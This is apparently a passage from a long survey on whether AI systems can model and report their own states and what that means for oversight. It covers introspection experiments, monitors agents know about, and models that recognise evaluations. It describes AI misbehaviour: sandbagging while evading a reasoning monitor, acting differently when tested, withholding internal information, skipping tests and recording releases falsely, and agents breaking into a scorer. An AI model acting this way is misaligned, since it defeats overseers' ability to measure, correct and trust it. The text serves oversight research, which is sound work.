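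This case differs from the box game, in which a model became falsely certain of winning because it treated its own choice as evidence. Two copies of the same program tend to choose alike, so the correlation still holds for the choice the agent is making now. In the box game, the model picked at random, and its pick was no longer connected to the prize. An agent that conditions on its own actions needs a self-model good enough to tell these cases apart.

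Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes a practical advantage of predicting one's own actions. In the paper's example, a robot is cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms makes it misbehave. If the robot ran AIXI, it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that plans only its next action and predicts its later ones could learn that it misbehaves there and stay out.

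But the same agent may wrongly lack confidence in itself. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent wants to reach a nearby island and can swim well, but isn't sure it would choose to swim once it was in the water. It may never jump in, and so never find out whether it would. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself would act almost optimally, but has since marked the theorem as broken.

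An agent that is certain of its own choice faces a different problem. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that can take either $5 or $10. If it is certain that it will take the $10, it can't use conditioning to work out what would happen if it took the $5, because the calculation divides zero by zero. An intervention still has a definite result, since it replaces whatever normally determines the choice. But it requires specifying which part of the world counts as the choice, and Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent has a model that does so. In Wyeth's design no finite history has probability zero, so the division is always defined, but it is an open question how the agent behaves when some actions become extremely unlikely.

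### Leaving the agent out

None of these constructions would run on a real computer, so practical designs need something simpler. A forum post, *World-models containing self-models*, suggests an agent could learn to predict its own future from experience, the same way it learns everything else. The post begins with an agent whose world-model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Such an agent can plan badly because it assumes it will always be free to choose its later actions.

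Suppose the release agent can switch on a fast mode that earns it 5 points but disables the tests for the rest of the week. Four risky releases remain. The agent's records show that untested risky releases lose 5 points on average and tested ones lose 3, but not that fast mode prevents testing. It therefore plans to take the 5 points and test all four releases. The releases go out untested, so it loses an average of 2 extra points on each, or 8 in all, and ends up 3 points worse off than if it had left fast mode off.

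The post's solution is a second model that predicts the next state from the current state alone. The agent uses the first model for the action it is considering and the second for everything afterwards. Because the second model learns from what happened, it includes the effects of fast mode without representing the agent as a separate part of the world.

A reply in the discussion objects that this averages over the agent instead of modelling it. If something in the agent's code affects the outcome, the agent won't know until that code runs. For example, if engineers changed the release agent's rule for choosing tests, the second model would keep predicting the old behaviour until it had data from enough new releases. An agent that could reason about its own code might foresee the change. This is a serious weakness for an overseer, because a forecast of the agent's behaviour is most useful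 when the agent is updated.

### Using a rough self-model

The post's author answered that the world-model could include an approximate model of the agent. Such a model can be very simple. The rule "I test risky releases and skip the rest" would correctly predict the agent's choice for 8,300 of the 10,000 releases in the original log. The agent could then examine its reasoning in more detail only when a decision depended on it.

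But a hypothesis about the agent would not have enough computing time to run the agent's whole calculation. An agent that considers every hypothesis up to l bits long and runs each for time t needs about 2ˡ × t in total. For 20-bit hypotheses that run for one second each, that is about 12 days. A hypothesis about the agent would therefore have one second to predict the result of a 12-day calculation. That requires a shortcut, and there is no general theory of when a shortcut exists or how far to trust it.

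The two sides largely came to agree that self-modelling is one case of the broader problem of reasoning about calculations too large to carry out. Demski and Garrabrant mention logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, as an early attempt at this. They add that rough and detailed models of the same world often don't match, so an agent also needs a way to translate between them.

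A rough self-model may still be accurate, though the objection shows that this isn't guaranteed. People predict their own behaviour fairly well without simulating their brains. An agent's habits may be simple even when the calculation behind them is enormous.

### A predictor with no self-model

Some researchers have proposed building AI systems without self-models. They argue that a predictor unaware of its own existence couldn't plan to influence the world through its answers. Developers might search a large set of predictive programs for the one that best fits the text of the internet, and that program might know a great deal about the world without recognising itself as part of it.

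Critics reply that nobody knows how to ensure this. A predictor that learns about computers, AI companies and language models has most of what it needs to infer that it is probably a language model. It doesn't need a perfect copy of itself to infer this, so the impossibility of such a copy doesn't support the proposal.

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, another forum post, argues that training pushes language models towards self-models. A helpful assistant has to predict what users want, which depends partly on what they expect of the assistant, so it benefits from representing itself as others see it. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it supports only a limited kind of self-model, since a system could represent the assistant that users expect without representing anything about its own internal workings.

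Even if developers could build a predictor with no self-model, it might not be safe. Removing the self-model might prevent deliberate planning, but the predictor's answers would still affect people and the outcomes it predicts, and training could still favour answers that made the world easier to predict. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, simple learners exploited their influence on later data, although nothing in their design required a self-model. Removing the self-model would also make the predictor worse at forecasting events that depend on its own answers.

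### Forecasting an agent from outside

The diagonal argument applies only when the prediction can influence the action, so an overseer can avoid the contradiction by keeping the prediction from the agent. If the overseer has a copy of the agent, its exact inputs and any random numbers it will use, the overseer can predict the agent's action by running the copy. This takes about as much computation as the agent uses, and it becomes unreliable if the agent can see the result or distinguish the copy's situation from its own.

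A forecast of an agent's behavior can still be useful when the agent sees it, unless the agent reacts strongly to it. Suppose an agent would normally test 90% of risky releases, but in a random 10% of cases it does the opposite of whichever action is more likely under the forecast. If the forecast is above 50%, defying it means not testing, so the agent tests 90% of the remaining 90%, or 81%. A forecast of 81% is therefore correct. But if the agent defied the forecast in more than about 44% of cases, no forecast except 50% could be correct.

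An overseer should therefore reject any claim that a system can predict its own actions perfectly in all circumstances, including after it reads the prediction. But the theorems are no reason to accept poor self-prediction in ordinary work. An agent that wrongly predicts whether it will test a payment release probably has a bad self-model, and better training might improve it. Finding out how much today's language models know about themselves requires experiments.

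The theory offers less help to an overseer with far less computing power than the agent. With a reflective oracle, a weak machine can look up the probabilities of a much stronger machine's actions, but according to the forum discussion, this has no obvious counterpart on real computers. The overseer instead has to find regularities in the agent's behaviour and test whether they continue to hold.

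## Language models' reports about themselves

An overseer can ask a language model why it did something, what it knows, or what it would do in another situation. Asking takes much less work than studying activations. But language models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so a model can give a convincing account of its inner workings whether or not the account is true. Even a true account may not be caused by the state it describes.

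Suppose an overseer asks the release agent whether it considered a release risky, and some pattern in its activations represents risk. The answer could match that pattern in three ways.

| How the answer arises | If someone changes only the internal pattern |
|---|---|
| The agent's answer draws on the pattern directly | The answer changes |
| The agent reads its own log, sees that it ran the tests, and infers that it considered the release risky | The answer changes only if the agent's actions do |
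| Payment code in the release activates the pattern and separately makes "risky" a likely answer | The answer stays the same |

All three can give accurate answers for months, but they go wrong under different conditions. An agent that bases its answer on whether payment code is present will be wrong about a risky login release, even if it represents the risk internally. In 2025, Morris and Plunkett called this third possibility causal bypassing.

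### Three definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They applied this definition to Google's Gemini models. One model wrote a short poem about elephants, described its creative process, and claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no way of doing. They conclude that the model was imitating how people talk about writing, and they don't count this as introspection.

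In Comșa and Shanahan's second case, the model had to report whether its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word, was high or low. The model can't observe this setting, but it can read its own text, which a high temperature makes stranger. They accept a correct answer as a minimal example of introspection, because the setting affected the text and the text affected the answer.

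Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this standard is too low. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, and say that a system introspects if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as a human example, since people know that they are hungry without watching their own behavior.

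Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria.

- **Accuracy:** The description is true.
- **Grounding:** The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because it learned that sentence in training is accurate but not grounded.
- **Internality:** The influence doesn't pass through text the model has already written.
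- **Metacognitive representation:** The model represents the fact that it is in the state and doesn't merely put the state into words. If researchers stimulate the activations for "love" and ask the model what it is thinking about, it may start with "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because that word has become likely.

The temperature report fails Lindsey's third criterion, and it also fails Song and colleagues' test if an outsider can judge the text equally well. The test and the criteria can also give different results. A report can draw directly on an internal state that any outsider could have guessed. Such a report gives the overseer no new information today, but it may stay accurate when conditions change and outsiders' guesses become wrong. Overseers therefore need reports based on privileged access when they want new information, and grounded reports when they want accuracy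 in new situations.

### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access by having models compete to predict each other. They first fine-tuned a model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, phrased as questions about hypothetical cases, such as whether it would continue a number series with an even number or what the second character of its reply would be. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on datasets it hadn't trained on.

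They then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first one's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was generally stronger. In another experiment, further training changed a model's behaviour without giving it any facts about the change, and its predictions about itself changed to match, which facts memorised in the first round of training would not explain.

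The ability was narrow. The models struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training didn't carry over to related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may internally work out the answer it would give and then identify the property it was asked about. If so, an overseer could usually get the same information by running the model on the case and checking its answer.

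Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a different objection. Two models may predict each other badly simply because they are different, so a fair comparison needs a very similar model, such as the same one trained from a different random start. They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, they measured the probability the model assigned to each sentence, and separately asked the model which sentence was better.

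The models did well at picking the grammatical sentence, whether judged by their answers or by the probabilities they assigned, but the two methods often disagreed about which sentence a model preferred. Agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. More importantly, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than would be expected from its similarity to other models. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, also gave no evidence of privileged access.

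The two sets of results are compatible. Song and colleagues tested models with no training in self-prediction, and before such training, Binder and colleagues' models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

In their temperature study, Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models for factual, neutral or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). After each sentence, the model said whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. The instruction and the temperature both influence the text, and the models attributed the instruction's effects to the temperature. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and they did not beat chance in either case.

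### Planting a concept in the activations

The surest way to test grounding is to change an internal state directly, which none of these experiments did. Lindsey did this in Anthropic's Claude models with a method called concept injection. He recorded a model's activations when he asked it about a word such as "dust", then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern for the concept. He added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

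A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, said it detected an injection before mentioning the injected concept, and then named that concept correctly. With the injection at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

The prompt was the same with and without the injection, and the model detected the change before its own text could have revealed it. So in the successful trials, the reports were accurate, grounded and internal. Lindsey says he has only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

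Lindsey also tested simpler explanations. The injections did not make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answered no to, which is evidence against a general bias toward yes. The model still succeeded in 18% of trials when it could talk about any concept after answering no, which suggests that it was not claiming detections just to be able to talk about the injected concept. Random patterns had to be much stronger than concept patterns before the model detected any, and even then it detected only 9 in 100.

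The failures matter at least as much to an overseer. When Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high injection strengths, the concept dominated the answers, which stopped making sense. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. An overseer who doesn't already suspect this kind of interference would probably not ask the question that reveals it. Some versions of the models trained to avoid refusals also often reported an injected concept when there was none.

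Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how a grounded report can be false. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if he also added the "bread" pattern to the activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. This answer depended on the model's earlier internal state, but it was wrong because Lindsey had chosen the word.

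Other researchers accept that models can notice injections but disagree about what this means. Singh and colleagues argued in 2026 that the models may only be detecting that something is abnormal. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) makes a related claim in its title. Lindsey's trials with random patterns are consistent with that claim, because the words the model said it noticed had no discernible order. Hahami and colleagues found that simple yes-or-no tests partly measure a general shift towards answering yes, but this criticism did not hold for harder versions of the task.

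### Which components produce the report

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task designed to meet these objections. The prompt contains ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers score only the first piece of text the model produces, so it can't use its own output as evidence and no other model has to grade a free-form answer. Guessing at random among the ten words would be right 10% of the time.

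| Model | Correct word after an injection | False alarms without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 12% |

These averages are slightly too favorable to the models, because the researchers kept only the concepts that had worked best in a preliminary round. The averages also combine very different results from different versions of the task. When the ten labels were digits in shuffled order, the Llama model reported a nonexistent injection 87% of the time.

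The researchers then looked for the responsible attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in a text to another. They copied the outputs of chosen heads between runs with and without an injection, much as in an interchange intervention. In each model, they found a set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, 3–4% of the total, that influence whether the model reports a change. One or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which word the model names.

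Their most informative test combined two injections. In a run with no injection, they replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one word, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word in 38–40% of runs and the gate heads' word in only 3–5%. In a run with a real injection, resetting the gate heads suppressed the report even when the router heads still carried the location. An overseer could therefore be misled by a model that answers "none" while holding the relevant information internally.

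The concepts that models reported more easily changed the activations only a little more than the others did, but the changes lined up better with what the gate heads respond to. So whether a model reports a state depends partly on how the reporting mechanism responds to it, and a large internal change can still go unreported. The experiments covered models of up to 12 billion parameters and one kind of artificial disturbance. Zou and colleagues leave open whether the same heads take part in free-form reports.

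*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that the components that detect anomalies also help to report signals that arise in the model without outside interference. Transfer between detecting anomalies and reporting these signals was moderate, so the anomaly detector may be only part of a larger reporting mechanism.

### Describing a learned preference

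Injected concepts are unlike anything a model encounters in ordinary use. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) instead studied preferences that models had acquired in training. The researchers trained models to make choices on behalf of fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might choose washing machines according to fixed weights on noise, price and three other attributes. The weights were random and never stated in training, so a model couldn't infer them from common sense. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute.

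In Qwen3-32B, the ability to describe the preferences emerged well after the ability to act on them.

| Training steps | Correlation of choices with the intended weights | Correlation of reports with the model's own choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model was not trained to describe its preferences. An overseer who saw only its choices would have had little reason to expect such a difference in the reports.

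Atkinson and colleagues then switched off the newly trained parts of the network, layer by layer. In the later version of the model, the preferences depended on parts 5–6 layers earlier than in the first version. The researchers suspect that a model can describe a preference only if the network stores it in an early enough layer for its existing language machinery to use. An experiment with the smaller Qwen3-14B supports this. The model failed to describe its preferences accurately when training could change all 40 layers, but did much better when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20.

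If a report and a decision draw on the same stored preference, the same parts of the network should matter for both. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on the choices of one new character. In each pair, the model built on the early version described its preferences inaccurately, and the model built on the later version described them accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every newly trained component contributed to decisions and to reports, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

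These scores only approximate causal effects, so the researchers also intervened. They kept the components that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest of the new components, and measured how well the model did on the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8–12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the effect.

This is the most promising result for oversight, because nobody has to understand or check the report itself. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the result distinguishes the groups, not individual models. A model with a low score might still report its preferences correctly through some other mechanism. The models that reported accurately were also all built on one version of Qwen3-32B and the inaccurate ones on another, so some other change between the versions could explain part of the difference.

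### Training a model to report its internal states

If models report few of their states by default, developers can try to train them to report more. Li and colleagues did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), using answers from interpretability tools as training data. According to Atkinson and colleagues' summary, a model needed significantly less data to learn to explain itself than to explain a different model.

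*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) points out two limits of that design. The explanations describe a frozen model, not the current state of the model that gives them. In two of the three tasks, the researchers also fed the internal state back in as part of the input, so the method partly resembles an external decoder that reads another network's activations.

Training a model on reports about its internal states can easily teach it what to say without making those states the cause of what it says. Suppose the company trains the release agent to say whether it considered a release risky, and takes the correct answers from a reliable probe of its activations. Suppose also that 30% of releases contain payment code, and that the risk pattern is active in 90% of those and 5% of the others. An agent that says "risky" whenever it sees payment code will be right 93.5%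 of the time without using the pattern. It will be wrong in the other 6.5% of cases, where only the payment code or only the pattern is present, and where the overseer most needs an honest report.

Geiping tried to prevent this. His main test used models in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each piece of text. He trained the models to answer questions such as which expert the router in layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". The answer isn't in the text, and in one of the models a random guess would be right one time in 256. He calls the ability proprioception, after people's sense of where their limbs are, because an outsider with access to the network can check every answer.

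Training changes the network, so an answer recorded earlier may describe a routing decision the model no longer makes. The model could then learn to match that answer only from clues in the text. Geiping therefore took each correct answer from the same run he was training on. He also gave less weight to examples whose answers a simple table of words and their usual experts would have predicted.

The models learned to answer most questions about routing, next-word probabilities and the predictions available at intermediate layers. They couldn't learn to report how much of the routing weight the top expert received. When training changed a model's routing, its reports mostly followed the new routing. Routing reports worked to varying degrees in the four model families tested: LFM, OLMoE, Qwen and GLM.

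Two further tests bear on whether the reports draw on the routing decision itself. Tiny rounding differences sometimes tip a near-tie between two experts, even on identical text. In those cases the models usually named one of the two, but were no better than chance at picking the one the router had chosen. This would be expected if a model estimates its likely routing from the same information the router uses. But when Geiping changed the routing from outside, the models reported the altered choice more often than chance, except when he replaced the top expert with a random one. This suggests that the reports depend at least partly on the actual decision.

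Geiping doesn't identify the components that carry these reports, and his definition of proprioception doesn't require any particular route. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* proposes interventional training as the remedy. If developers change an internal state during training without changing the text, clues in the text no longer predict the right answer, so training favors using the state.

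### Written reasoning as a self-report

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers often treat this text as an account of how the model reached its decision. Unlike the reports above, the text can also be a cause of the answer, because the model reads it as it continues writing. The text doesn't meet Lindsey's internality criterion, but it could be more useful than introspection if the model does the important part of its thinking in the text.

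A language model's written reasoning is faithful if it accurately states what caused the model's answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can misstate those causes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and others, found that the circuits that produced faithful reasoning differed from those that produced fabricated reasoning.

One kind of test changes a possible cause of a decision and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Suppose the overseer adds a note to the release agent's instructions that a manager wants the release out today. Out of 100 risky releases, the agent now ships 40 without tests, up from 10 without the note. The note must have caused at least 30 of those 40 decisions. If the agent's reasoning mentions the note in only 5 cases, the note caused at least 25 decisions without being mentioned.

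The overseer can also change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. For example, it could replace "this release changes the payment code" with "this release changes only the help pages" and let the agent continue. If the agent now skips the tests, the sentence influences its decision. If it still runs them, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have decided to run the tests before it wrote the sentence, looked at the code again, or recognised that the new sentence wasn't its own. In Lindsey's "bread" experiment, the model disowned a word that he had inserted, so the last explanation is realistic.

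Reasoning can be useful without being completely faithful. It is monitorable if a reader can tell from it when the model is doing something it shouldn't. An agent might give a muddled account of why it skipped the tests but still reveal in its reasoning that it planned to record a risky release as safe. Monitoring works best on tasks too hard for the model to do without writing down intermediate steps, because the text must then contain information the model needs. It works less well when the model can do the relevant thinking internally.

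As with a probe, training against the monitor can make the text less informative. If the company penalises an agent for mentioning false records, the agent may just stop writing about them.

Overseers have to measure monitorability again for each new model, and it does not necessarily improve as models become more capable. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. An overseer who assumed that a monitor set up for an earlier model would catch as much in the new one would have been too confident.

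### Using self-reports in oversight

A report's value as evidence depends on both its hit rate and its false-alarm rate. Suppose someone has tampered with an AI system's activations in 10% of its runs, and the system detects this as well as Claude Opus 4.1 did in Lindsey's best condition. If it reports nothing, the chance of tampering falls only from 10% to about 8%, because it misses four cases in five. A positive report is much stronger evidence. However, no false alarms in 100 trials is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and at that rate the chance of tampering after a positive report would be 43%.

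A positive report is therefore best used as a lead. If the release agent reports that it considered a release risky and shipped it anyway, investigators know which release to examine and which internal pattern to look for. They can then check the claim by changing the pattern and asking the agent again. A denial shouldn't close an investigation, because the gate heads can block a report about a state that the model does represent.

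The reliability of a report also depends on the kind of question. In training, researchers can check reports about routing decisions, next-word probabilities and simple preferences against the facts. Overseers mostly want to know about plans, motives and hidden knowledge, and nobody can reliably check reports about those. Researchers have long hoped that models trained to report checkable states will become more honest about states that can't be checked. One reason for doubt is that Binder and colleagues' models did not generalise even to closely related tasks, although those were 2024 models with narrow training.

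Better self-knowledge could also make oversight harder. Lindsey warns that introspective models might become better at deception, and Binder and colleagues warn that models might use what they learn about themselves to get around human control. Overseers sometimes steer a model by adding patterns to its activations, and a model that detects the steering may change its behavior in response. Zou and colleagues suggest monitoring the gate heads for signs of detection, which would not require the model to report it.

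## Assessing an agent that responds to being assessed

A model that detects interference with its activations may also detect that someone is testing it. If the test then causes it to behave differently, the overseer learns how the model behaves in tests but not how it behaves in normal use.

### Monitors the agent knows about

The effect of a new monitor depends on whether the agent can take it into account. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) calls an intervention pre-policy if the agents know about it when they choose their policies, and post-policy if their policies stay the same. To predict the effect of a pre-policy intervention, the modeller changes the game and then works out which policies the agents will choose. For a post-policy intervention, the modeller works out the agents' policies in the original game, then applies the intervention while holding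 those policies fixed. In a diagram with mechanism nodes, a pre-policy intervention acts on a mechanism and a post-policy intervention acts on an ordinary variable.

In their example, a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university. An automated hiring system then decides whether to offer the worker a job, based only on the worker's education. The worker gains 5 points from getting the job. A hard worker loses 1 point by going to university, and a lazy one loses 2. In one equilibrium, every worker goes to university, and the system would reject anyone who hadn't.

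Now suppose a lottery sends half the workers to university. If the hiring system keeps its old rule, it rejects the workers who lose the lottery, and workers average 1.75 points. If it takes the lottery into account, its best rule is to hire everyone, because the losers are as likely to be hard-working as the winners. Workers then average 4.25 points. Hammond and colleagues stress that the difference lies in what the agents know when they choose, not in the order of events. A monitor that the company installed years ago can still be a post-policy intervention if the agent does not know about it.

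In the original log, the release agent left 300 of 3,000 risky releases untested, and 9.8% of all releases caused outages. Suppose the company adds a monitor that catches 80% of untested risky releases and tests them itself. If the agent doesn't know about the monitor, it behaves as before, and the outage rate falls to 9.1%.

An agent that knows about the monitor has a reason to stop testing. Under the earlier scoring, the agent loses an average of 3 points when it tests a risky release but only 2.6 when it leaves the release to the monitor, as long as nobody penalizes it for the monitor's delay. If the agent leaves every risky release to the monitor, a fifth of them go out untested. The company can prevent this by deducting a point for each release the monitor catches, which raises the agent's average loss from leaving a release to the monitor to 3.4 points.

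| Monitor | Outage rate if the agent doesn't know | Outage rate if it knows and adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the releases it catches | 9.1% | 10.7% |
| Also deducts a point for each catch | 9.1% | 8.9% |

A secret trial of the first monitor would suggest that it prevents outages, but announcing the monitor would cause more outages. The secret trial would also fail to distinguish the two monitors, although the second is much better once the agent knows the rules.

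Language models also respond to monitors they know about. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Noah Siegel told models to underperform on purpose while a monitor read their reasoning and answers. Of the attempts that lowered the score, the monitor approved 2–6% when the models didn't know about it and 16–36% when they did. Most models also became worse at underperforming when they tried to avoid notice.

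*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework to interventions that only some of the agents can see. For example, the company might hide its monitor from the agent but tell its engineers, who could then check the agent's work less carefully. The paper also models commitment, in which one party gains by fixing its policy before the others choose. The one-point deduction needs this kind of commitment, because it changes the agent's behaviour only if the agent expects the company to apply it.

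### What the agent does when it suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than put to real use. A model can recognize an evaluation on one occasion but not when given the same evaluation again.

Suppose an agent skips required tests on 2% of the tasks it takes for evaluations and on 20% of the others. It recognises 80% of evaluations and mistakes 10% of real tasks for evaluations. Then

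measured rate = 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

deployed rate = 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%

The agent skips tests more than three times as often at work as the evaluation suggests. Running more evaluations would only make the overseer surer of the 5.6%. The gap is the product of two differences:

gap = (20% − 2%) × (80% − 10%) = 12.6 percentage points

The first difference measures how much the agent acts on its belief, and the second measures how well it detects evaluations. If either is zero, there is no gap. An agent that recognises every evaluation but behaves no differently in them gets an accurate score, and so does an agent that would behave differently but can't tell which tasks are evaluations.

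An overseer might try to correct the score by discarding every evaluation in which the agent's reasoning mentions a test. If the agent mentions a test in half of the evaluations it recognises, the remaining evaluations give a rate of 8%, still far from 18.2%, because the agent recognised two-thirds of them without saying so.

If the overseer could instead set the agent's belief directly, so that it thought every evaluation was a real task, the measured rate would be 20%. That is slightly too high, because the agent sometimes mistakes real work for a test and behaves better, but it is much closer than 5.6%.

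### How well models detect tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models detect evaluations. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it seemed to serve a real-world purpose or an assessment. A transcript's score is the share of answers that called it an evaluation.

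The main result is each model's AUROC, the chance that it gives a random evaluation a higher score than a random transcript of real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each of the three commercial families did best, so later models may well do better. The agent in the example, with its rates of 80% and 10%, would score 0.85, so its ability to detect evaluations is realistic, at least for a model that is asked whether a transcript is an evaluation.

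In ordinary use, nobody asks a model whether it is being tested, so Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which neither Li and colleagues nor earlier researchers have tested. They also had to collect their examples of real use from public sources, which probably differ from any company's actual traffic.

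The study also found a confounder in how researchers measure awareness. Six models each judged coding transcripts written by all six, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's the most like real use. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. If the real transcripts come from different models than the evaluations do, a judge can seem to detect tests when it is partly recognising the author. Having the judge rewrite up to nine of the last messages in a transcript didn't remove the effect. Li and colleagues recommend taking real transcripts from the judge's own model family, and offer a statistical correction for when these are unavailable.

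*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and found that all of them distinguish evaluation from deployment internally at some layers. That doesn't mean they all recognize that they are being tested, since some may only be reacting to format, such as multiple-choice questions or an unusually sterile prompt. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tries to separate real recognition from these reactions.

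This distinction affects the remedy but not the size of the gap. A model that is more careful with multiple-choice questions will score too well on a multiple-choice test whatever it believes, so convincing it that the test is real would change nothing.

Developers report related findings in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Li and colleagues write that a model may recognise an evaluation without saying so, citing Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. They also list the card for Claude Opus 4.7, from the same month, among the studies in which changing awareness-related activity shifted safety-relevant behaviour. Their clearest figure comes from the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose stated awareness of being evaluated rose from 20% to 80% over training. These are companies' reports on their own models. Stated awareness is also a lower bound on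 actual awareness, because models that don't write out their reasoning mention evaluations less than 1% of the time.

### Whether detection changes behaviour

The evidence that models act differently when they recognise a test is much more mixed than the evidence that they can recognise one. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues of the compliance gap, the difference in how often a model complies with requests depending on whether it thinks it is being observed. The gap was above 1% in only 5 of 25 models. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

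Other researchers have found that models' awareness of being tested can affect their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several of their experiments. In one, inserting or removing thoughts about evaluation in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. In another, Abdelnabi and Salem steered models' activations to change their test awareness. This shifted safety-related behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the shift varied between models.

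A model that knows it is being tested doesn't always look safer than it is, so an overseer can't assume that its rate of bad behaviour is always higher in deployment than in testing. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave worse in a test because it thinks its actions there have no consequences, or might use its knowledge of the test to cheat. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

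The overseer needs to change only the model's belief that it is being tested, but steering experiments may change more than that. If the pattern that represents "this is a test" overlaps with the pattern that makes the model refuse harmful requests, removing the test pattern also weakens the refusal pattern. The model would then refuse less often even if its awareness of being tested had no influence on refusals.

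Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They collected passages in which reasoning models wrote that they were probably being tested, and ranked the networks' neurons by how differently they behaved in those passages. They then held the top neurons at their average values from the rest of the reasoning. Without this intervention, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. With 5,000 neurons held fixed, at most 1.4% did. Holding random neurons fixed had little effect, and scores on general ability tests didn't change.

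In one model, QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell. To find out why, Feng and colleagues looked at requests for which the model mentioned no test before or after the change. With 30,000 neurons held fixed, refusals on these requests fell from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% when the neurons were chosen at random. Removing sentences about tests therefore can't explain this drop.

The researchers then repeated the intervention while preserving the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. By comparing the two versions, they divided the fall in refusals among three routes.

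| Route from the neurons to fewer refusals | Share of the fall |
|---|---|
| The reasoning no longer mentions a test | 4–10% |
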